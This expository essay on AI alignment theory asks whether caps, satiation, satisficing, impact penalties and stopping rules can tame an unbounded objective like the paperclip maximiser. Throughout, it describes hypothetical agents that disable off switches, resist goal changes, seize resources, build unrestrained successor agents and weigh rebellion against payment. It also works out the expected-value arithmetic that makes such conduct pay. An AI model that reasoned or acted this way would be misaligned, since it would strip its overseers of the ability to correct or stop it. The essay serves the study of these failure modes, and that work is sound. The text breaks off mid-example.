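# Can an aesthetic sense, satiation or a stopping rule make an unbounded objective safe?

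## An unbounded objective and the patches proposed for it

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper on superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first uses it to illustrate that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and that a very capable system could have a completely arbitrary goal and resist any attempt to change it. Later, he describes a well-meaning team of programmers who create such a machine by accident. They make a mistake in its goal system, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

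Bostrom returned to the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises two relevant kinds of failure. In "perverse instantiation", a system satisfies the wording of its goal in a destructive way that nobody foresaw, for instance by manipulating people's facial muscles when told to make them smile. In "infrastructure profusion", a system diverts most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of this second kind.

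Many people who encounter the example propose fixes. Commenters under the reading-group notes suggested an energy budget, a rule to settle for good enough, a loop that ends when an alarm condition is met, and an instruction to make ten clips and then do nothing. Each is a patch, meaning a condition, term or limit that a designer adds to an objective or an agent to block a foreseen bad result without changing the rest. Whether a patch works depends on what in the agent produces the bad result, and simple arithmetic is enough to check.

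### How the agent ranks its plans

An objective, or utility function, is a rule that gives every outcome a score. Let N be the number of paperclips that ever exist, and let the score be N. Since the agent rarely knows exactly what a plan will lead to, it calculates the plan's expected score by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an expected utility maximiser as an agent that always follows a strategy whose expected score is at least as high as that of any other available strategy.

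Suppose the agent runs one clip factory and has two plans. Under plan A, it continues as usual and is certain to make 1,000,000 clips. Under plan B, it mortgages the factory to build a second one. There is a 0.6 probability that this succeeds and the agent makes 3,000,000 clips, and a 0.4 probability that it defaults on the loan and makes only 100,000.

Expected N under A = 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

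Expected N under B = 0.6 × 3,000,000 + 0.4 × 100,000 = 1,840,000

The maximiser picks B. A human owner might well pick A, because a first million is worth more to most people than a third million. But the agent's score is linear in N, so every clip adds exactly as much as the first. The objective is unbounded, meaning that more resources or effort can always raise the score. Yudkowsky adds in the encyclopaedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* that the agent need not calculate perfectly. It only has to prefer the action it expects to lead to more clips, out of any two it has evaluated.

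### Why a clip-maker needs steel, and needs to stay switched on

A paperclip weighs about a gram, so a tonne of steel makes about a million of them. Acquiring another tonne therefore raises the score by about a million, minus the clips forgone to acquire it. The same calculation applies to every further tonne, however large the existing stock of steel.

Let R be the number of further clips the agent expects to make if it keeps running, p the probability that its operators switch it off before it makes any of them, and c the number of clips it expects to lose by disabling the off switch. Leaving the switch alone loses p × R clips on average, so the agent disables it whenever p × R is greater than c. If R is 500 million, p is one in a hundred and c is 10,000, the agent expects to lose 5 million clips by leaving the switch alone and 10,000 by disabling it. The danger of an unbounded objective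 comes from R. If R can grow without limit, disabling the switch eventually becomes worthwhile even when the operators will almost certainly never use it. Because c includes the risk that the operators notice and retaliate, a weak agent under close watch may do better by leaving the switch alone, but only while it remains weak.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the same argument with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) claimed that, without special precautions, such a robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) derives this behavior from the robot's objective. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no chess and so has very low utility, and nothing in a simple chess objective puts a negative weight on murder. In *The Basic AI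 Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining the logic to his friends. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the reading-group notes, objects that stories of this kind project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This may be fair to some science fiction, but it misses the argument, which doesn't assume any urge to dominate. The inequality above only compares one number of paperclips, multiplied by a probability, with another number of paperclips.

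Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point into the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from alteration, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. An agent would protect its goal for the same reason it would protect the switch, since it will make fewer clips if its programmers convert it to making staples. Bostrom qualifies all of this. An agent might rewrite its own goals to make a promise credible to a trading partner, or drop part of an objective that takes too many resources to store. Expansion is worthwhile when it takes few resources, as it would for a civilisation with self-replicating space probes,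 but it may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks such technology or arrives after its competitors have taken everything.

Tarsney tests how general the thesis is in a model where the agent's goals are unknown. He represents a choice as a decision tree, and each position in the tree by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent can still bring about from there. He then assigns the agent's scores for outcomes at random, favouring no outcome over another. If one position offers every lottery that a second position offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Shutdown leaves a single lottery, which a running agent could usually also get by doing nothing, so survival is nearly always the better option.

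Tarsney acknowledges that this may predict little. Real choices mostly open some possibilities and close others, and in many such cases no measure of power ranks the options. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. His proof uses a finite list of outcomes with scores between 0 and 1, so the advantage of survival does not depend on the objective being unbounded. A patch that bounds the score may therefore remove the value of producing the billionth tonne of steel but not the value of staying switched on.

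Thorstad (2026) makes the main recent objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that earlier writers tended to treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Evidence for the first claim is therefore not by itself evidence for the third.

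This argument has little force against the paperclip maximiser itself, which by stipulation has no other values to hold it back, but it gives good reason to doubt that anyone will build such an agent. It also explains why a second preference looks like a promising patch.

Thorstad also challenges a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Shutdown is a state with no options. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, say) that the agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents should tend to enter Dreamland. Either the danger has an easy remedy, or agents would see Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, in which case counting options was never a good guide to their behaviour. This is a fair objection to arguments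 that rely on our ignorance of the agent's goals. It doesn't affect the p × R calculation, where the goal is known. Dreamland contains no paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser would avoid it for the same reason it avoids the off switch.

Current AI systems get their behaviour from training, and nobody writes an objective such as N into them, so the paperclip maximiser is a model that has to be checked against real systems. Tarsney notes that large language models are not particularly agentic on their own, though developers can embed them in larger systems that plan and act towards an objective the user supplies.

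### Five places to put a patch

Each kind of patch alters a different part of the agent. The table shows how one simple patch of each kind affects the agent's choice between the two plans above. Without a patch, the agent picks B.

| Where the patch acts | Rule with the patch in place | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Maximise the expected value of N, counting no clips beyond 1,000,000 | A |
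| The acceptance rule | Accept any plan whose expected N is at least 1,000,000 | Either |
| The list of things valued | Maximise the expected value of N + w × L, where L is 1 if the next valley keeps its beauty and 0 if the second works spoils it | A if w is above 840,000; B if it is below |
| The running process | Maximise the expected value of N, with a counter that halts the machine at 1,000,000 clips | A, while the counter works |
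| The strength of the search | Draw at random from the best tenth of the plans a human manager would propose | B half the time, if one proposal in twenty is like B and the rest are like A |

With the cap, success under plan B scores no more than plan A delivers anyway. B's expected score falls to 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 100,000 = 640,000, so plan A now has the higher expected score. An objective like this has satiation, meaning that beyond some level, more of the good adds little or nothing.

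A cap changes the score, while a good-enough rule changes how the agent chooses. The capped agent is still a maximiser. It compares every plan it can think of and takes the one with the highest expected capped score, however small the margin. An agent with a good-enough rule, called a satisficer, keeps the original score but accepts any plan that scores high enough. One commenter in *Superintelligence 12* appealed to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people choose this way, taking an adequate answer and moving on to the next problem. The drawback, shown in the table, is that A and B both pass, so the rule gives no reason to prefer A to B.

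The counter produces the same choice as the cap, but for a different reason. The cap gives clip number 1,000,001 no value, whereas the counter leaves it as valuable as any other clip and only prevents the agent from making it. Anything that defeats the counter therefore raises the score. The commenter who suggested the alarm-condition loop, with triggers such as a rise in the human death rate, saw this difficulty and wondered whether designers could keep the alarm's existence from affecting the objective.

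With a second preference, the choice between the plans depends on w, which sets how much scenery counts relative to clips. Plan B is expected to produce 840,000 more clips than plan A, so the valley survives if its beauty counts for more than that many clips.

The last row describes a quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of the plans that a trusted source would produce. Here q is one tenth and the trusted source, or base distribution, is a human manager. Plans like B make up a twentieth of the manager's proposals, and so half of the best tenth. The objective is still N, with no cap or second term, but the patch limits how far the agent goes in search of a high score.

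### Four tests for a patch

A patch that handles Plans A and B may still fail in harder conditions. Four such conditions recur in the literature, and any patch should be tested against each of them.

The patch can fail when the agent is uncertain, because over-verification, or repeatedly checking that the target has been met, can turn a finite target back into an open-ended project. The table leaves out this uncertainty. An agent has only evidence about how many clips there are, and evidence can always improve. Bostrom describes an expected utility maximiser with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to verify repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and acquiring resources for further checks, as long as no alternative action has a higher expected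 score.

A patch should still hold when the agent can build or become another agent. A counter in one machine's control loop does not bind a program that machine writes or a contractor it hires. Omohundro's chess robot copies itself onto other computers. Bostrom points out that software can easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates, so the survival of one particular machine need not matter much as long as something continues to pursue the goal. A successor here means anything that continues the work after the original agent has stopped. A patch passes this test if the agent has a reason to build the same restraint into its successors, or a reason not to make any.

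The third test concerns loopholes. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* states that an AI programmed with a restriction will often have reason to pick a strategy as close as possible to the banned one. A clip-maker forbidden to buy a second factory may lease one for 999 years. The lease is the nearest unblocked strategy, the permitted plan most like the forbidden one. The AI picks it because the ban removes one plan from the ranking but leaves in place everything that put that plan near the top.

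The fourth test covers harms the designers never thought of, unlike loopholes, where they foresaw the harm but worded the ban badly. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry describes a system that has to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for human happiness, and ends up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible induces tumours in every living person because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would understand its instructions so crudely, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he put the tumour plan to it. The refusal is some evidence that training can supply values nobody listed. But GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question, and an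 agent that maximises a written score has only the values in that score and any others its designers thought to add.

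## Capping the goal: finite targets and satiation

A cap is the most direct way to deal with an agent that never has enough. It worked in the choice between plans A and B, where an agent with no use for more than a million clips kept its one factory and didn't take the loan. But a designer can write a cap in several ways, and the differences matter once the agent has to take a risk or has steel left over.

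### Four ways to write the cap

The table below compares scores for a target of a million clips, each of which values a million clips at 1 or very nearly 1. The third column shows how the agent chooses between 900,000 clips for certain and a gamble with a 0.1 chance of a million clips and a 0.9 chance of none. The last column shows what the agent does when it knows it has a million clips and still has steel left.

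| Score | Formula | 900,000 for certain, or the gamble | A million clips and spare steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if N is at least 1,000,000, otherwise 0 | Gamble (0.1 against 0) | Indifferent |
| Flat cap | min(N, 1,000,000) ÷ 1,000,000 | 900,000 (0.9 against 0.1) | Indifferent |
| Smooth curve | N ÷ (N + 1) | 900,000 (almost 1 against 0.1) | Makes more |
| Set point | 1 − (distance of N from 1,000,000) ÷ 1,000,000 | 900,000 (0.9 against 0.1) | Makes no more |

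The threshold suits a customer who accepts only complete orders. But because 999,999 clips score the same as none, an agent on course to fall short loses nothing by gambling, so it takes any gamble that improves its chance of making the full million. The flat cap removes this incentive because a near miss earns nearly the full score.

Neither score gives the agent a reason to stop. Once a million clips certainly exist, halting scores 1, but so does turning the rest of the county into paperclips. A maximiser may pick either, and its choice could depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which its program lists the plans. If the agent has even the slightest doubt that it has made enough, making more scores higher. Suppose one clip in a thousand is defective and only sound clips count. A run of 1,001,100 clips leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shortfall, and another hundred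 clips, or 100 grams of steel, reduces that to less than one in a billion. Making these spare clips is harmless, but doubts that spare clips cannot remove cause serious trouble.

The smooth curve approaches 1 but never reaches it. The first clip adds a half, and the clip after the millionth adds about a trillionth. The objective is still unbounded even though the score has a ceiling, because another clip always raises the score a little. An agent would therefore keep making clips for as long as it had idle steel, but it would hardly take any risk to make more. Once it had a million clips, all the paperclips the universe could supply would add at most a millionth to its score, so it would risk losing its million clips to get the rest only if the chance of success were better than 0.999999.

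A set point also penalises excess. It resembles homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar near a fixed level, and researchers have tried goals of this kind on language models. If the set point is a million clips, the agent has a positive reason not to make another once it has them. But it can no longer make a hundred extra to be sure of reaching the target, so if it is unsure whether it has 999,999 clips or 1,000,001, it has to count them.

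With a set point, the agent's behavior also depends on what N counts. If N counts every paperclip that ever exists, a rival's clips lower the score, and the agent has a reason to close the rival's factory. If it counts only the stock in one warehouse, the agent can ignore rivals, but it has a reason to stop thieves, rust and the owner's customers from reducing that stock.

### Why checking beats halting

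In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applies the argument about the 32 paperclips to a target of a million. He explains that the agent can never be certain it has met the target, because it might have hallucinated making the clips or have false memories of making them. Lowering the target to ten clips, as in *Superintelligence 12*, doesn't help, because the agent would still have some doubt that it had made ten.

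A recount raises the agent's expected score only because the agent can replace any clips it finds missing. The count alone doesn't raise the score, because averaged over everything it might reveal, the agent's probability that a million clips exist is the same afterwards as before. An over-verifying agent therefore needs not only sensors but also a working factory, a reserve of steel and operators who leave it switched on.

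Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes an agent that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, and if converting all reachable matter into pink cars makes at least one pink car slightly more probable still, it prefers that plan to both. More generally, according to the entry, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every probability distribution over outcomes, there is another that it prefers and that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule) to achieve.

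If a plan leaves any energy unspent, the condition implies that some better plan spends it, so no plan that leaves energy unspent can be the best. This holds even if the gains are small and the score has a ceiling, because a score can keep rising through 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on without ever reaching 1. All four capped scores meet the condition if a little more energy always adds a little more certainty. The smooth curve meets it even without any uncertainty, as long as energy can be turned into clips.

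That "always" is open to dispute, because recounts with the same camera share the camera's faults. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that its software counts clips that don't exist, a thousandth recount does not reduce that chance. An agent with no other source of evidence would then gain nothing by continuing. But an agent that can build things could still reduce its doubt by building a different kind of instrument. Shared faults therefore give it a reason to switch from harmless recounting to building new equipment, which is more dangerous.

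A second reply is that drastic checking is itself risky. Seizing the world's computers to recount paperclips would provoke resistance, which is more likely than a miscount that has survived a thousand recounts. This reply works well when the agent still has something to lose, for instance because it must deliver another million clips next year, but it is much weaker for a single order. If the million clips already exist, nothing people do afterwards can lower the score, and if they don't, stopping guarantees that the order stays unfilled. So the agent prefers quiet checks to provocative ones, but it prefers either to stopping. A deadline would make late checks worthless, though deadlines have their own problems.

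In a Google talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) illustrated the problem with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagined Mickey writing a program for the broom that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and searches for an action with a high expected score. The broom earns nothing per bucket, so it has no direct incentive to overfill. But if it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it keeps fetching water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

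Soares distinguishes two mistakes in this program. First, Mickey left out most of what he cares about. Soares's examples of missing terms are a penalty of 10 for a flooded workshop, a penalty of a million for a death and a bonus of 0.2 if the result is funny. Second, Mickey told the broom to maximise an expectation, which turns a bounded task into an open-ended one. Correcting only the first mistake would not be enough, because a broom penalised for flooding would keep the floor dry and use its spare resources to protect the water level some other way.

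In the transcript that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published while he directed it, Soares adds that a system with a modest overall task may contain subprocesses that each maximise something else, such as efficient memory use. A cap on the overall score does not limit those subprocesses.

### The arithmetic of recounts

Suppose the agent has the threshold score and has just finished production. Its doubt, the probability it assigns to the order being incomplete, is 0.001. Each recount, together with any repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. After k recounts the expected score is 1 − 0.001 × 0.1^k, before any deduction for effort. The last column of the table subtracts one millionth of a unit of utility for each recount.

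| Recount | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected score | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.000899 |
| Second | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.000089 |
| Third | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |
| Fourth | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 | −0.0000001 |

Without the cost, every recount in the table has a positive gain, and so would any further recount. The agent therefore recounts forever, even though all its recounts together would add less than 0.001. With the cost, it stops after three recounts, because the fourth would gain 0.0000009 and cost 0.000001.

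This repair doesn't require the designer to set the penalty for recounting exactly. Each recount removes nine-tenths of the agent's remaining doubt, and the agent keeps recounting as long as that reduction is greater than the penalty. If the designer sets the penalty ten times too low, the agent makes four recounts instead of three, and if the penalty is a thousand times too low, it makes six. If each recount removed only a hundredth of the remaining doubt, the agent would still stop, after 230 recounts.

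The form of the cap also affects the result. Under the flat cap, if the only doubt is whether a single clip is missing, at most a millionth of the score is at stake. The first recount gains less than a billionth, so the agent doesn't make it. But if the doubt is whether the warehouse is empty and the agent imagined the whole run, the same value is at stake under the flat cap and the threshold, and the agent makes its three recounts under either. Bostrom's hallucinated paperclips raise this larger doubt, so a more gradual cap does not answer his objection.

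The cost also doesn't stop the agent from resisting shutdown while it works. The agent disables its off switch when p × R, the probability of shutdown times what it expects to gain by continuing to run, is greater than the cost of disabling the switch. Suppose p is 0.01 and disabling the switch takes as much effort as one recount, which costs a millionth. Before production, R is nearly 1, so the agent expects to lose about 0.01 by leaving the switch alone, far more than the cost of disabling it. Just after production, R has fallen to 0.000996, the net gain from three recounts, but p × R is still about ten times the cost. R falls to zero only after the third recount. The agent then has no reason to resist shutdown, but it may have disabled the switch long before.

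### What the price has to cover

People stop counting because they have other uses for their time and money. An effort penalty is a crude substitute for those other uses, and it discourages only the use of resources it covers. An agent that pays for its own electricity has a reason to get a contractor to do the counting. If the designer also charges it for the contractor's fee, it has a reason to use volunteers. Any resource the designer leaves out carries no penalty, so the agent will use it until using more no longer helps. Harm to other people also carries no penalty if the designer leaves it out, and leaving it out repeats Mickey's first mistake.

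A high penalty on everything doesn't solve the problem either. If making each clip also incurred a penalty of a millionth of a unit, making a million clips would incur a penalty of one unit. The finished order is worth only that much, so the agent would do nothing.

An impact penalty tries to account for all of this at once by subtracting from the score a measure of how much the agent changes the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) writes the new score as U = u − μR, where u is the task score, R is the size of the impact (a different R from the one in the off-switch calculation) and μ sets how heavily the impact counts. One of the paper's proposals compares the world in which the AI is on with the world in which the signal to start it never arrived, using millions or billions of assorted facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers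 of the Shanghai stock exchange. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The main weakness of such penalties is that the agent minimises only the impact the formula measures, so any harm the formula misses goes unpenalised. For example, the agent might build a second agent without greatly changing its own abilities, then do nothing and incur no further penalty while the second agent pursues the goal without restraint.

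Armstrong and Levinstein also require u to be bounded, with a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach, because otherwise the AI could accept a huge impact penalty in exchange for a huge gain on the task. If u is the number of paperclips, making two billion clips outweighs a penalty of a billion. If u cannot exceed 1, no plan with a penalty above 1 is better than doing nothing at no penalty. A cap alone does not stop the agent, but combined with the penalty it limits how much impact the agent could ever find worthwhile.

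Setting μ is harder than setting the penalty for a recount. Designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that they might lower it a million times without any effect and then, at the next step, skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There may be no safe range at all, because if people notice that the AI did anything, the news could influence economic policy or the future of AI research, which would already count as a large impact.

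Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five gridworlds, small simulated mazes in which an agent moves one square at a time. For each auxiliary goal i, let Q_i be the best score the agent could expect on that goal after a given action. The penalty adds up the differences between Q_i for the chosen action and Q_i for doing nothing:

Adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (sum of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)|) ÷ scale

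Here λ sets how heavily impact is penalized, and the scale is the sum of the Q_i values if the agent does nothing. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a human and disabled its off switch. An agent with the full version of the penalty avoided the side effects in all five mazes, even though the researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random and never told the agent what counted as a side effect. This is good evidence that preserving many arbitrary abilities can protect things nobody listed, at least in a world of a few dozen squares.

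Small changes to the formula brought failures back. One version compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. This agent rescued a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase was broken in the comparison world. A second version penalised only losses of ability. It disabled the off switch, since staying on is not a loss. When λ was above 1, the version that learned by trial and error never reached its goal.

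*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces a fixed λ with one that an algorithm adjusts while the system runs, and offers guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a guarantee is valuable for errors that operators can survive and learn from, but less valuable against a single error they would not survive.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a task and find that a formal definition remains elusive. Even with a good definition, the agent would still be maximising. Arbital points out that it would try as hard as it could to push its impact towards zero, searching through strange plans for an improvement in the twentieth decimal place. This is over-verification again, now applied to the impact penalty, and such an intense search is likely to find any subtle flaw in the measure.

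Armstrong and Levinstein note that several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact, which the designers could prevent by making each AI indifferent to the others. But they call this a patch for one particular issue and observe that "repeated patching of an idea does not end when the idea is safe", but when nobody can think of another reason why it is unsafe.

### Making large gains hardly worth having

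A proposal from 2026 uses satiation for a more limited purpose. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill do not expect a capped AI to stop working. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they argue that developers should train AIs to place quickly diminishing value on resources such as money and computing power, so that a misaligned AI would rather accept a small payment than gamble on seizing everything. The utility function they recommend, for wealth of w dollars, is

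u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), with α = 0.01 as their running example.

Like N/(N+1), this function always rises and never reaches 1. It has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means the agent's choices between gambles don't depend on how rich it already is. An AI with this function prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose the AI's utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01x), so even the whole universe is worth at most 1 to it. It thinks a rebellion has a 0.5 chance of winning it the universe and a 0.5 chance of leaving it with nothing, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects its developers to honour their promise of x dollars with probability 0.51, so cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This is greater than 0.5 once x reaches about $394, which is equivalent to about ten cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. An AI that valued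 resources linearly would cooperate only if it were promised more than half the universe.

The bargain works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. If it thought it had a 0.6 chance of winning and a 0.51 chance of being paid, no sum would be enough, because even an infinite payment would be worth only 0.51. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and recommend the method for AIs that are not yet so powerful. They also warn against too much risk aversion, because an extremely cautious AI would steal $10 with a 0.99 chance of success rather than cooperate for a 0.51 chance of $394.

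Diminishing value can make an AI spend more on checking its work as it gets richer, because each dollar matters less to it. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter had suggested that diminishing value is also necessary to stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it had measured its finished task correctly. Suppose an agent adds the utility of its own money, as given by the formula above, to one unit for a completed order, and each recount costs a dollar. If it has $100, that dollar is worth 0.0037 to it and the first recount would gain only 0.0009, so it makes none. If it has $2,000, the dollar is worth about 0.00000000002, and it makes eight recounts. A strong taste for money would restrain its checking better, but would also make rebellion more attractive.

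Thornley and MacAskill discuss a related danger. An agent near the ceiling of its utility has little to gain from more resources and much to lose from a catastrophe, so it might try to take control to rule catastrophes out. They reply that the agent could use its payment to soften a catastrophe, and that a CARA agent values this almost as highly as prevention. This reply is weaker when the risk is already tiny. If an instruction would multiply a very small risk of catastrophe by a thousand, the agent would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its payment in the worlds where the catastrophe happens. They therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of unconstrained welfare maximisation.

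Whether developers can train such preferences is an empirical question, but ordinary training already has some effect in this direction. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. A ten per cent rise in a model's ethics score went with a fall of two to eight per cent in its appetite for risk. However, this general caution may not put a ceiling on the value a model places on resources.

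In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models directly for that form on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on gambles with astronomically large prizes. The language model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2% of the astronomical cases before fine-tuning on worked answers and about 70% after. The improvement is large, but the model still chose the equivalent of rebellion about a third of the time, so this training can't serve as a failsafe.

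In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried training models on descriptions of the preference instead of examples. They wrote short first-person constitutions, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as they would if given the constitution. They then tested the models in changed formats, for example with words in place of numerical probabilities or with the model acting through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles did as well or better.

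The side effects are a reason for care, since aiming for a particular utility curve can evidently produce a cruder trait, such as timidity or impatience. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in every test near the point where a CARA agent should be indifferent, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

These experiments also rely on stated choices about hypothetical money, which are very different from a real opportunity to seize power. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thornley says he is unsure whether developers can make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, but thinks the chances are good enough to justify trying. He thinks the chances are somewhat better for earlier systems, which could then help align later ones. One participant in the LessWrong discussion would also choose risk-averse systems if he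 could, but applies "some big discounts" to the benefit, partly because he expects AIs that reveal their misalignment to provide much less convincing evidence than the proposal assumes.

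## Accepting any good-enough plan

A capped agent keeps recounting its clips because it is still looking for the plan with the highest score. A satisficer needs only a plan that is good enough. Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956 to describe how people choose when they lack the information or time to work out the best option. They set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. If nothing reaches it after a while, they lower the level. Many used-car dealers set prices this way. They start near the middle of the range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if a car hasn't sold after 24 days.

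Simon's account includes an order of search as well as a threshold. A dealer with an unsold car thinks of cutting the price long before he thinks of burning down a competitor's dealership, so he never has to consider whether arson would also be good enough. A formal rule for an AI agent loses this protection if it keeps the threshold but drops the order.

### Two rules for being content with nine

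Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an agent whose score is the number of paperclips, N, and whose target is nine. There are two ways to write such a target, with E standing for the expected value:

Capped maximiser: choose the plan with the highest E[min(N, 9)]

Satisficer: accept any plan with E[N] of at least 9

The first rule is the flat cap again. The table compares how the two agents treat four plans, each of which produces no clips if it fails.

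| Plan | E[N] | Satisficer | E[min(N, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clips with probability 0.9 | 9 | Accepts | 8.1 |
| Ten clips with probability 0.99, after a recount | 9.9 | Accepts | 8.91 |
| A billion clips with probability 0.999999, using all the steel in the county | 999,999,000 | Accepts | 8.999991 |
| 10^101 clips with probability 1 in 10^100 | 10 | Accepts | 9 × 10^−100 |

The capped maximiser has to use all the steel in the county, because that gives it the best chance of nine clips, while the satisficer can stop when it is 90% sure of ten. For Armstrong, this is the attraction of satisficing in theory, since the agent doesn't need to count obsessively or use up the universe. The drawback is that the satisficer also accepts the last plan, which a commenter suggested. That plan is a lottery that almost certainly produces nothing but has an expected value of ten clips. The capped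 maximiser gives it a score of practically zero.

A designer could combine the two rules and accept any plan for which E[min(N, 9)] is at least 8. The agent would then reject the lottery and could still stop at 90%. Arbital considers a similar rule for its car-painting agent, which may adopt any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95 when one pink car is worth 1. Arbital notes that this rule permits mild plans but doesn't exclude extreme ones, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of a pink car also passes. Similarly, the combined rule still accepts the plan that uses up the county's steel.

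### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser

Armstrong argues that an agent able to rewrite its own program has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. Let U be the score. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes one with a lower expected U. So, in general,

E[U if an agent maximises U] ≥ E[U if an otherwise identical agent satisfices U]

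Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold. A maximiser in the same position would do at least as well, so the satisficer could also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser. If the strategy takes a thousand careful steps and the rewrite takes one, the rewrite is easier. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless designers program exceedingly good criteria against every variant of this move. He allows an exception where other agents penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser.

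The inequality is sound, but the argument about ease also assumes that the agent prefers easy plans, which doesn't follow from having a threshold. A pure satisficer would accept either the thousand steps or the rewrite. The rewrite becomes likely only if the agent considers short plans first or is penalised for effort. The effort penalty that stopped a capped agent from recounting could therefore push a satisficer towards rewriting itself.

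Forbidding the agent to edit its own code would not be enough. One commenter observed that a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to build a maximising "minion" that gathers resources, and that the minion may carry on unsupervised once the original agent is satisfied. Another added that a paperclip-making machine that copies itself would be dangerous even if it were not a maximiser. The satisficer's rule allows it to build either machine, because the rule sets a minimum for the expected number of clips but no maximum.

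### The game show

So far, becoming a maximiser is only one acceptable plan among many. A commenter called BruceyB constructed a case in which it is the only one. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine clips, and if she turns those down, ten. As a satisficer, she can't turn down the nine, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, she can expect:

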